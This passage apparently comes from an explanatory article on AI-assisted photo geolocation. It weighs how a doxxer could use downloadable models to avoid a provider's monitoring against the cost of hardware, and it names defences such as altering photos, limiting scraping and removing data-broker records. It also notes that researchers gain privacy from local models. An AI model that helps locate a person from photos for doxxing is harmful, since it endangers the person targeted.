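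He gives up some accuracy, but less than one might hope. In Anthropic's test, Kimi K3 came within a kilometre about 70% as often as the best model. The larger obstacle is that the strongest downloadable models need expensive hardware. He could instead rent access from a hosting company, which could choose to monitor him. Many people who act on impulse after a breakup will use whatever chatbot is already on their phone, so the provider's measures still matter for them.

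Altering photographs, limiting scraping and deleting data brokers' records work against a doxxer whichever model he uses, because they change the information available to it. Downloadable models also let the researcher avoid the drawbacks of monitoring. She can examine the video on her organisation's own computers, where no reviewer will read her notes about witnesses and no government can get them from an AI company.
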